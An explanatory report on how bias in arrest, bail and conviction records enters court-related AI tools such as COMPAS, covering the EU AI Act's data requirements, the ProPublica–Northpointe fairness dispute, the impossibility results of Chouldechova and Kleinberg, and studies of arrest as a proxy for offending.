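# Bias in the training data of AI used in court-related decisions, and the checks the EU AI Act requires of providers

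## Court-related AI systems and how bias enters their data

Courts, prosecutors and probation services use AI systems to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, to search and analyse law and evidence, and to draft rulings. Many of these systems learn from records of earlier arrests, bail decisions, convictions and judgments. If those records misrepresent a group of people, the system can reproduce the distortion in new cases.

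In the European Union, AI systems used in court-related decisions can fall under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act's obligations increase with the risk a system poses, and Article 10 sets requirements for the data used to develop high-risk systems. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed parts of it and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems with effect from 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*.

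### Three kinds of system

A risk assessment tool is software that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. It combines facts about the person into a percentage or a category such as "high risk". A judge may consult the result when deciding on bail, and a probation officer may consult it when writing advice for the court. The best known is COMPAS, an American tool that was the subject of a public dispute over race in 2016. The Dutch probation service, which advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and convicted offenders, used a tool called OxRec but paused its use in February 2026. The Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026) the same month.

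Search and analysis tools work on legal texts and case files. The simplest are search engines that find judgments by keyword or by area of law, such as family maintenance or financial crime. More advanced tools take the facts of the pending case, pick out precedents that seem to match and suggest how they apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish systems that only retrieve sources from those that also assign a meaning, resolve an ambiguity or draw a legal conclusion from them. The guidelines give the example of a tool for judges who handle many similar claims. It extracts the facts of each claim and clusters them, finds similar earlier decisions, and drafts passages for the new ruling based on the outcomes of those decisions. In England, the Ministry of Justice plans to test assistants that analyse case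 material, research the law and identify cases ready for trial in the Crown Court, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England* (2026).

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, can go further and draft the ruling. The European Commission describes a system that analyses the circumstances of the case and the submissions, identifies the applicable law and case law, and generates a draft judgment or parts of one, in particular the reasoning and the decision. The *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), from the Council of Europe's commission for the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ), describes a similar tool in Bulgaria. Its model was trained on anonymised decisions that judges had selected across various fields of law, and the tool generates draft judicial acts based on binding case law and on decisions chosen by appellate and cassation judges.

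That inventory held 176 tools by June 2026, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. CEPEJ put 33 of the 51 under decision support, 9 under document search and 2 under predicting the outcome of litigation, with many tools in two categories. Earlier entries were mostly ordinary digitalisation, while a large share of the newer ones are language models for research and drafting. Transcription, anonymisation and chatbots for the public make up much of the rest, which have less direct influence on what a judge decides.

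CEPEJ knows of no court process that runs fully automatically without human supervision. The judiciary of England and Wales accepts AI as support for judicial decisions but rules it out as a replacement for them, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026). Shenzhen's courts have used an AI-assisted trial system in more than 600,000 cases since June 2024, on the principle that judges alone bear judicial responsibility, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (第一财经) in *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026).

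A responsible judge is a safeguard, but a limited one against problems in the data, because a judge who sees a score or a draft would usually be unable to inspect the thousands of records behind it. There is also little evidence from the tools' use in practice. CEPEJ found that countries have no systematic way of collecting data on how these tools affect justice, and it found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate.

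### How a model learns from labelled records

A simplified reoffending predictor might have three inputs: a person's age, number of prior arrests, and home district, coded 1 for the eastern part of a city and 0 for anywhere else. The developer collects records on 10,000 people whom judges released some years ago. Each record contains the three inputs and a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. The label is 1 if the police rearrested the person within two years and 0 if they did not. Training a model on labeled examples like these is called supervised learning.

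The finished predictor might look like this, with numbers invented for the purpose:

z = −0.5 − 0.04 × (age − 18) + 0.25 × (prior arrests) + 0.6 × (district)

probability of rearrest = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line only converts z into a number between 0 and 1. For a 28-year-old with two prior arrests in the eastern district, z is −0.5 − 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.2, which gives a probability of about 55%. If the same person lived across town, z would be −0.4 and the probability about 40%. If the developer sets the cut-off for "high risk" at 50%, this person is classed as high risk only because of their address.

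A training program sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary values, computes a probability for every person in the data and compares it with the label using a penalty called the loss. Under the usual loss for this type of model, the penalty for a person whom the police rearrested is −ln(0.55), about 0.60, if the formula gave a 55% probability of rearrest, and −ln(0.40), about 0.92, if it gave 40%. The program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty and repeats this until the average stops falling. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes the general case as a search for the function f that minimises the average of J(f(x), y) over the training data, where x is the inputs, y the label and J the penalty. Because the penalty measures only agreement with the records, people have to judge separately whether the records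 are a sound basis for training.

The developer does not train on all 10,000 records. A plausible split is 6,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing, and Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines each of these sets by its use:

- Training data serve to fit the system's learnable parameters, which in this predictor are four numbers: the constant and the three weights.
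- Validation data serve to evaluate the trained system and to tune what training does not fit, for instance whether the effect of age should level off after 40. They help to prevent overfitting, where a model reproduces accidents of its training records, and underfitting, where it is too crude to capture real regularities.
- Testing data serve for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance before the system goes on the market or into service. A developer who looks at them early and adjusts the model has lost that independence.

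A good test result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because all three sets in this example come from the same 10,000 records, and whatever distorts the training labels distorts the testing labels in the same way. A predictor that reproduces the habits of one police force will do well when the developer tests it against arrests by that force.

Lawyers debate whether such a simple formula legally counts as an AI system, and *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?* by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues explores where classical statistics ends and AI begins. But the formula learns in the same basic way as much larger systems. A language model is also trained to minimise a penalty, though its labels come from the text itself. The model predicts the next word from the opening of a passage, and the penalty is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability.

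### Five points at which bias enters

Bias here means a systematic distortion in data or outputs that treats groups differently without justification. The three-input predictor is enough to show where this bias comes from.

The training sample contains only people a judge released, since someone in custody cannot be rearrested on the street. If judges released members of one group only when their cases looked unusually safe, the model learns about that group from a few unrepresentative members.

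The label records whether the police arrested a person, not whether the person committed a crime. A burglar who escapes notice gets a 0, and someone arrested by mistake gets a 1. The same amount of crime produces more 1s where patrols are denser.

The data also depend on how each police force defines and records a "prior arrest". One force may log three charges from a single night as three arrests, while its neighbour logs them as one. Two people with the same history then have different arrest counts in the model's data. If the first force covers the area where most members of a minority live, the higher counts mainly affect that minority.

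A developer who leaves ethnicity out of the training data may still include it indirectly through addresses. In a segregated city, a person's home district is a proxy variable for ethnicity, an input that partly stands in for a trait missing from the data. Deleting the ethnicity column therefore does not remove ethnicity's effect on the model, and it makes that effect harder for the developer to measure.

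Finally, suppose that officers spent years arresting young men from one minority for conduct they overlooked in others. Those men now have longer arrest records and more rearrests. Every entry in the data may accurately record what the officers did, but training penalizes the model when its predictions don't match the records, so its weights come to reflect the officers' old practice.

Suresh and Guttag describe several ways bias can arise. Representation bias occurs when the data include too little information about part of the population. Measurement bias occurs when inputs or labels are poor substitutes for what they are meant to measure, and their example is using arrests to measure crime. Historical bias occurs when past or present conditions would lead to an unwanted result even if the data were perfect. For example, a complete and accurate record of every crime could still reflect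 the conditions that led to more crime in poorer neighbourhoods.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often, and its performance improves when she adds many more pictures of women. Her colleague tries the same solution on a model that rates female job candidates as less suitable, but sees no improvement because his labels are ratings by human assessors, and the added ratings contain the same prejudice. The reoffending predictor can have both problems. More records would help with a group that the sample barely covers, but more arrest records from the same police force would not change what an arrest means.

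Bias can also arise after data collection. Developers can apply one formula to groups that need different ones, or test the system on the wrong population. A judge may also interpret a risk score in a way its designers did not account for.

The system's output can then affect the records used to train it. *FRA Report on artificial intelligence and discrimination*, a summary by the International Ombudsman Institute of work by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gives the standard example from policing. If biased crime records shape a prediction and officers patrol only the area it points to, they will mainly detect crime there. Their new arrests become the next round of training data, which creates a feedback loop. The small predictor could also create one if its scores led probation officers to watch residents of the eastern district more closely and so catch more of their violations.

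### Statistical bias, unequal outcomes and unlawful discrimination

"Bias" can mean a statistical error, a difference between groups or a breach of the law, and using the same word for all three causes a good deal of confusion. Any of these can occur without the others.

Statistical bias is a systematic gap between an estimate, or a sample, and the quantity it should represent. Suresh and Guttag give the example of selection bias, where the distribution of the training data differs from that of the real population. Statistical bias need not disadvantage any group. If a software fault inflated everybody's recorded rearrest rate by the same amount, the predictor would overestimate the risk for all of them alike. A model trained on statistically unbiased data may still work less well for some groups. A minority that makes up 5% of the population supplies about 300 of 6,000 training records even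 in a perfectly drawn sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for its members.

Unequal outcomes are differences between groups in what a system produces. Demographic parity requires the predictor to class the same share of each group as high risk. Equality of opportunity requires it to flag the same share of each group among only the people who did have the recorded outcome. A statistically sound model can fail such comparisons. If the police in fact rearrest 45% of 19-year-olds and 12% of 50-year-olds, an accurate predictor will class far more of the 19-year-olds as high risk. Judging whether that difference is acceptable requires an argument beyond the statistics.

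Whether a tool discriminates unlawfully is a legal question. EU law broadly distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favourable treatment on a protected ground such as ethnic origin, from indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Using the home district as an input might be indirect discrimination, depending on how heavily the disadvantage falls on a protected group, how much the district adds to the prediction and whether a less harmful input would serve the same purpose. Direct discrimination can occur even when groups have equal average scores. A tool that raised scores for some members of an ethnic group because of their ethnicity and lowered them for others would still be treating individuals by ethnicity.

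Statistics can serve as evidence of discrimination, but no single measure settles the legal question. Equinet's *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (2025), a guide for the public bodies that enforce equality law, has separate sections on ambiguous thresholds, statistical evidence in legal cases, and the fit between fairness measures and their legal foundations. The AI Act also distinguishes bias from discrimination. Article 10, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires an examination for "possible biases" that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. A provider may therefore have to examine a bias before anyone has shown a breach of equality law.

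### Provider and deployer

*Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) counts six main categories of actor in the Act's definitions. The provider and the deployer matter most for court tools. The provider is the person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or brand, even if the system is free. The deployer is the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

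When a company sells a risk assessment tool to a probation service, the company is the provider and the service is the deployer. Public bodies can also become providers. A justice ministry that commissions a drafting tool from a contractor and supplies it to the courts under the ministry's name is a provider, even if the contractor wrote all the code. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, so a court administration that builds a tool and runs it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

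The provider also defines the system's intended purpose in the instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation, and must meet the Act's requirements for training, validation and testing data. But the records usually come from police forces, prosecutors and courts. A company that buys or borrows them may have had no say in how officers and clerks made them, and may need those authorities to explain what an entry means.

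## 2016–2017: the COMPAS dispute and the conflict between fairness measures

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American nonprofit newsroom, reported that the COMPAS risk score was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, and a group of criminologists replied that the score predicted equally well for black and white defendants. Both sides used the same records from one Florida county and agreed on most of the figures, but they disagreed about which ones measure bias. Researchers soon proved that a score can meet both sides' standards only under conditions that rarely hold.

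### COMPAS and its use in court

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), the article that began the dispute, reports that Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, the head of a Michigan corrections programme, founded Northpointe in 1989. The company now trades as equivant.

The software combines a person's criminal file with answers to a questionnaire. It returns scores from 1 to 10 for several risks, including reoffending of any kind and violent reoffending. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The questionnaire has 137 items, among them whether a parent ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take drugs. None is about race. Most of the items are used in a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment, and do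 not count toward the risk score, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. The company keeps the formula secret, though its guide for practitioners says the risk scores are based largely on criminal history.

American courts used the scores at different stages. Broward County, Florida, adopted COMPAS in 2008 to relieve its crowded jails, and judges there received the scores when deciding whom to release before trial. Wisconsin introduced it statewide in 2012 and attached the results to the presentence report, which a judge reads before sentencing. Testing often came late. New York began a pilot in 2001 and had extended the tool to nearly all its probation departments by 2010, but it did not publish a full statistical evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not compare racial groups.

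It is hard to tell how often a score changed a decision, but it clearly did in one Wisconsin case. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified that he had not designed the software for sentencing, Babler cut the term to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without the score. In Broward, the judge who handled most release hearings said he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. Angwin and colleagues found only a slight correlation there between higher scores and longer detention before trial, and poverty could explain some of it, since poor defendants struggle to post bond.

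### ProPublica's count of the errors

ProPublica describes its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The journalists obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They then searched public records up to 1 April 2016 for later arrests, matching people by name and date of birth. They checked 400 random cases and found errors in 3.75%.

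The outcome was a new arrest within two years, the same period that Northpointe's guide gives for the score. Traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date did not count. For the error analysis the journalists kept 7,214 people for whom they believed they had two years of information, and treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. The counts for black and white defendants were:

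| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were arrested again, then looked at the scores COMPAS had given them. Of the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had given 805 a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. For white defendants the rate was 23%. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had scored low, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. So the tool's mistakes tended to count against black defendants and in favour of white ones.

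The best case for calling this bias concerns people who will stay out of trouble. Nothing in their later conduct justifies a high score, yet the black defendants among them were almost twice as likely to get one. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, worked out what that could cost them. Suppose a court gives the maximum penalty to everyone classed as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants then exceeds the average for white defendants by:

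(maximum − minimum) × (black false positive rate − white false positive rate)

If every high score led to twelve months in jail and every low score to none, the Broward error rates would produce a gap of about two and a half months in average sentences. Judges do not follow such a crude rule, but unequal errors lead to unequal punishment wherever high scores bring harsher treatment.

Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap. Chouldechova found that it persisted among defendants with few prior offences. Among people who were not arrested again, the odds of being classified as high-risk were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants before any adjustment, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and charge severity.

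### The case that the scores were fair

Northpointe instead looked at how many defendants with a medium or high score had a new arrest. Among black defendants with such a score, 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) did, compared with 505 of 854 white defendants (59%). This share is the positive predictive value, and a tool has predictive parity when the value is the same for each group. Northpointe argued that COMPAS met this standard. If anything, a medium or high score was wrong slightly more often for white defendants.

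Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion in September 2016 after reanalysing 5,278 of the defendants. They first calculated the AUC, the probability that a random person with a new arrest had a higher score than a random person without one. It was 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants. They then compared arrest rates within each risk category:

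| COMPAS category | Black defendants with a new arrest | White defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

A regression showed no significant difference by race in how COMPAS scores related to new arrests. A given score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for Black and white defendants, which is what calibration requires.

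This matters because a judge must decide before anyone knows what the defendant will do. Suppose a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of arrest for white defendants and a 40% chance for black defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently because of their race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give this as a reason to want calibration within each group. On this view, the higher average score of black defendants is not evidence of bias, because in the data Flores and colleagues used, 52% of black defendants were arrested again, compared with 39% of white defendants.

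Flores and colleagues also asked what would replace the tools. They cited decades of research in which statistical predictions were more accurate than unaided professional judgment, and worried that a mistaken charge of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment. They did not endorse COMPAS itself or the use of risk scores at sentencing.

Their criticisms of ProPublica's method were of mixed quality. They had a good point about one regression, in which ProPublica inferred a racial difference from a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold of statistical significance, despite a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also objected that Northpointe had designed the reoffending scales for people under supervision after conviction, whereas ProPublica studied people awaiting trial. But Broward County gave those scores to judges before trial, so the objection applies at least as much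 to the county.

Another complaint was that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. When Flores and colleagues grouped them with the low scores instead, the false positive rates fell to 14% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Far fewer people were wrongly classed as high risk, but the rate for black defendants rose from about twice the rate for white defendants to nearly three times.

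### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that the measures are tied together by arithmetic. For any one group, let:

- p be the base rate, the share of the group with a new arrest;
- PPV be the positive predictive value, the share of people classed as high risk who have a new arrest;
- FNR be the false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool classed as low risk;
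- FPR be the false positive rate, the share of people without a new arrest whom the tool classed as high risk.

Take a group of N people. The number with a new arrest is pN, and the tool correctly classes pN × (1 − FNR) of them as high risk. These true positives make up a share PPV of everyone classed as high risk, and the false positives make up the remaining 1 − PPV. So for every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives, which makes the total number of false positives:

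pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The false positive rate divides this by the number of people without a new arrest, (1 − p)N. The N cancels, leaving:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. In the first group, 500 people have a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags 300 of them. Because its PPV is 0.6, it also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people without a new arrest, so the FPR is 0.40. In the second group, it correctly flags 240 of the 400 people with a new arrest and wrongly flags 160 of the 600 without one, so the FPR is 0.27. Since the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the difference in FPR comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

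In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of about 42% and 26%. The actual gap was wider, mainly because COMPAS's false negative rates were also unequal. So some imbalance was unavoidable once the PPVs were equal, but not necessarily the one ProPublica found in Broward.

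A developer can choose which measure to leave unequal. Chouldechova considered holding the PPV for black defendants at the white level, 59%, and lowering their false positive rate to the white level too. Their false negative rate, the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the tool misses, would then rise to around 70%. She thought it might be better in some cases to let the PPVs differ, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. However, two people with identical scores could then receive different labels because of their race.

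Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group whom the tool scores at 60%, 60% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

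The short version of their proof needs only two equations. Calibration means that the scores in a group, written as numbers between 0 and 1, add up to the number of people with the outcome. Take two groups of 100, in which 50 and 40 people have a new arrest. Let x be the average score of people without a new arrest and y the average score of people with one. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups, so:

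50x + 50y = 50

60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. This is perfect prediction, where everyone who will not reoffend scores 0 and everyone who will reoffend scores 1.

The other exception is equal base rates. If 50 people in each group had a new arrest, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. A tool could meet all three conditions by giving everyone a score of 0.5, though a judge would learn nothing about the individual from that score.

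Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Broward had neither, with base rates 12 percentage points apart and an AUC of about 0.70. Replacing the software with people would not solve the problem, since the theorem applies to any way of assigning risk, including a judge's estimates.

The proofs do not establish which standard a court should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation. A sensible choice depends partly on the consequences of a high score. False positives do more harm when a high score keeps someone in jail than when it leads to an offer of drug treatment. Chouldechova limited her analysis of unequal penalties to uses where a high score leads to a worse outcome for the person scored.

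### An error in the Broward dataset

ProPublica published its data, which became perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), for example, used it to compare Hispanic defendants with others, because tools developed mainly on white people might work less well for minorities. The two-year file contained a mistake that went unnoticed for three years.

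In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found an error in ProPublica's data by plotting the dates on which defendants received their scores. The arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica correctly removed these defendants if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. The file therefore wrongly included 998 people, all with a new arrest. ProPublica had said in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its logistic regression included only people with two years of data.

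Removing the 998 lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The figures by race change as follows:

| | Black, as published | Black, corrected | White, as published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

ProPublica's main finding still holds. The false positive rates do not change, because they depend only on people without a new arrest, whom ProPublica had selected correctly. The false negative rates barely change, because the 998 extra people had medium or high scores about as often as the other people with a new arrest. The fairness measures also still conflict, because the corrected base rates differ by 13 percentage points.

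The correction does more to undermine the view of COMPAS as a reliable predictor. Among all defendants with a medium or high score, the share who had a new arrest falls from 61% to 52%, so the prediction was wrong for nearly half of them. The gap in positive predictive value between black and white defendants also widens from four percentage points to six, which somewhat weakens Northpointe's claim of predictive parity. Both Northpointe and Flores et al. used ProPublica's files without spotting the error, so the arrest rates in their replies are also too high.

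### State v. Loomis

In July 2016, seven weeks after ProPublica's article, a state supreme court ruled on the use of COMPAS at sentencing. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risk scales. The trial judge cited these ratings, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, when ruling out probation. The sentences totaled six years of confinement and five of supervision.

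Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process because the formula was secret and he could not test its accuracy, because it was based on the behaviour of a group, and because it took gender into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) and allowed judges to keep consulting COMPAS within limits. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can be supervised safely in the community.

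The court also required every presentence report with a COMPAS assessment to carry four cautions:

- Northpointe has relied on trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately classes minority offenders as higher risk.
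- Users must keep monitoring such tools and adjusting them as populations change.

On secrecy, the court reasoned that Loomis could at least check the facts used in the assessment. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including 12 earlier arrests. But he could not learn from those answers how much each one raised his score, or whether the comparison group resembled him. His expert witness testified that the judge did not know whether that group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

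The research before the court conflicted. A 2007 study for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there, while a 2010 study for the same system described it as reliable, though its violence scale did not meet the usual standard. The court cited ProPublica's findings and noted that Northpointe disputed them, but said it could not judge the science. A judge who reads in the cautions that studies have "raised questions" about minority offenders does not learn how large the difference is or what to do about it.

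### New arrests as the measure of reoffending

ProPublica and its critics both treated new arrests as a record of who had reoffended. Flores and colleagues did so when they attributed the racial gap in scores to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism". Barenstein's correction changed which people the dataset included, but still used new arrests as the outcome.

Chouldechova acknowledged at the end of her paper that arrests miss many offences. According to federal figures for 2015, American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She wrote that tests of a tool's fairness may be misleading if police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another. This problem would affect calibration and predictive parity as much as false positive rates, because all of these measures are calculated using the arrest record as the correct answer.

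## 2016–2021: what arrest, bail and conviction records measure

After the COMPAS dispute, researchers began to examine the arrest records that both sides had used to test the score. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang et al., 2021) noted that much of the fairness research after 2016 treated recorded outcomes as accurate and looked for bias only in the predictions.

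Arrest, bail and conviction records leave out the many offences that police never learn of, and they cannot show what a detained defendant would have done if released. If either gap is larger for one group than for another, a model trained on these records can learn a false difference between the groups or miss a real one.

### A worked example of label bias

In a hypothetical example, two groups each contain 1,000 people on probation. In each group, 300 people (30%) commit one new offence within two years. Police detect half of the offences in Group A and a third of those in Group B, perhaps because they patrol Group A's neighbourhoods more heavily. They make no mistaken arrests. The records show new arrests for 150 people in Group A (15%) and 100 in Group B (10%).

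If some input, such as home district, separates the groups, a model trained on these records will learn rates of 15% for Group A and 10% for Group B. It will rate Group A as 1.5 times as risky as Group B, although the two groups reoffend equally often. This is label bias, in which the gap between recorded and real outcomes differs between groups.

Testing the model on new records from the same police force would not reveal the problem. Of the people scored at 15%, 15% are arrested again, and of those scored at 10%, 10% are, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Comparing false positive rates between the groups might show an imbalance, but unequal base rates produce one even when a model is calibrated, and the developer could not tell whether the base rates differ because of offending or because of policing.

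The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the detection rate, and the developer knows only the recorded rate. If that rate is 15% for Group A and 10% for Group B, both groups may reoffend equally often while police detect more of Group A's offences. The same recorded rates would result if police detected half of all offences in both groups, and 30% of Group A and 20% of Group B reoffended. The model would be badly biased in the first case and would rank the groups correctly in the second, but the two datasets could be identical.

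Correcting the labels is harder still when people offend more than once. Someone who commits five offences has a 97% chance of at least one arrest if the chance is one in two each time, as in Group A, and an 87% chance if it is one in three, as in Group B. Among such people, Group A would look only about 1.1 times as risky as Group B, so a correction factor of 1.5 would be too large.

### Which violent crimes lead to an arrest

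The direction of the bias depends on the offence. Mayson's law review article *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) gives the usual example of drugs. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police arrest black people for it much more often. Researchers who wanted a less biased label therefore used arrests for violence, where officers have less discretion.

Fogliato and colleagues tested that choice on police reports from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016. They kept nearly 3.5 million violent incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, and calculated how often an incident led to an arrest:

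| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Arrest records leave out a larger share of the robberies and assaults known to the police when the offender is black, which is the opposite of the pattern for drug crimes.

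Across Tennessee, the arrest rate was 20 percentage points lower for black offenders than for white offenders, mostly because of where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In the Nashville area, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each area, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates. Memphis accounted for 51% of the state's incidents with black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for black offenders much more than the rate for white offenders.

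A tool trained on Tennessee's arrests would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis. It would also underestimate the risk of reoffending for people likely to commit rape compared with people likely to commit aggravated assault, because rape leads to an arrest much less often. The same distortion affects inputs such as the number of prior arrests.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many black offenders. Police may put less effort into less serious violent crimes when the victims are black, and residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help. Agencies may also record crimes differently, for instance by leaving out incidents that end without an arrest. The reports contain too little information to separate these causes.

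The findings also did not yield a usable correction for race. When the researchers adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the remaining link between race and arrest was small for assaults and varied by sample. White offenders were typically more likely to face arrest when the victim was white, but the link weakened or reversed when the victim was black. Applying one correction factor to all black defendants would therefore make some predictions worse.

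The table also includes only crimes the police knew about. Victim surveys suggest that Americans reported about two in five violent victimisations to the police in 2019. The table's data contain no information on wrongful arrests, and they count most Hispanic people as white.

### The case for relying on arrest records

In *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016) defended violent arrest as the least biased measure available. They studied the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when someone begins supervision. Its 15 items cover criminal history, work and education, relationships, substance abuse and attitudes, and add up to a score of at most 18. Lowenkamp worked for the Administrative Office of the US Courts, which developed the tool.

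The study matched black and white offenders by age, sex and type of offence, which left 33,074 people, and followed each for at least a year. The tool's AUC for predicting violent arrest was 0.72 for black offenders and 0.75 for white offenders. Among those the tool classed as moderate risk, police arrested 16% of black offenders and 14% of white offenders for violence. Average risk scores were 7.4 for black offenders and 6.2 for white offenders, and criminal history accounted for two thirds of that difference.

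Skeem and Lowenkamp considered whether this merely reflected biased past arrests predicting biased new ones. They rejected the idea for several reasons, some stronger than others.

They pointed out that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well in both groups. This does little to answer the objection, since the model in the worked example also predicts recorded arrests equally well in both groups. They also found that work, drug use and the other changeable factors improved the predictions even after accounting for criminal history. So the tool's predictions depend on more than past arrests, though the police may also watch unemployed people and drug users more closely.

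Victim surveys give firmer support. About 60% of robbery victims described their attacker as black, which roughly matches the arrest figures. Fogliato and colleagues accept that such a match suggests offenders of different races are arrested at similar rates on average, but their results also show large differences between cities and between offences.

The best evidence comes from studies in which similar tools predicted offences that people admitted to or that acquaintances reported. These results make it hard to argue that the tools measure only police attention. However, a tool can predict real offending within each group and still overstate one group's risk relative to the other's. In the worked example, that would happen if the model ranked people within Group A correctly but overestimated the risk for all of them.

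### Prediction from an unequal past

Mayson compares prediction to a mirror because any forecast relies on past patterns continuing. If police arrested one group more often in the past, an accurate forecast of arrests will show a higher risk for that group. The same is true when a judge predicts from experience, but the disparity is harder to see. Mayson argues that getting rid of the software would therefore hide the disparity without removing it.

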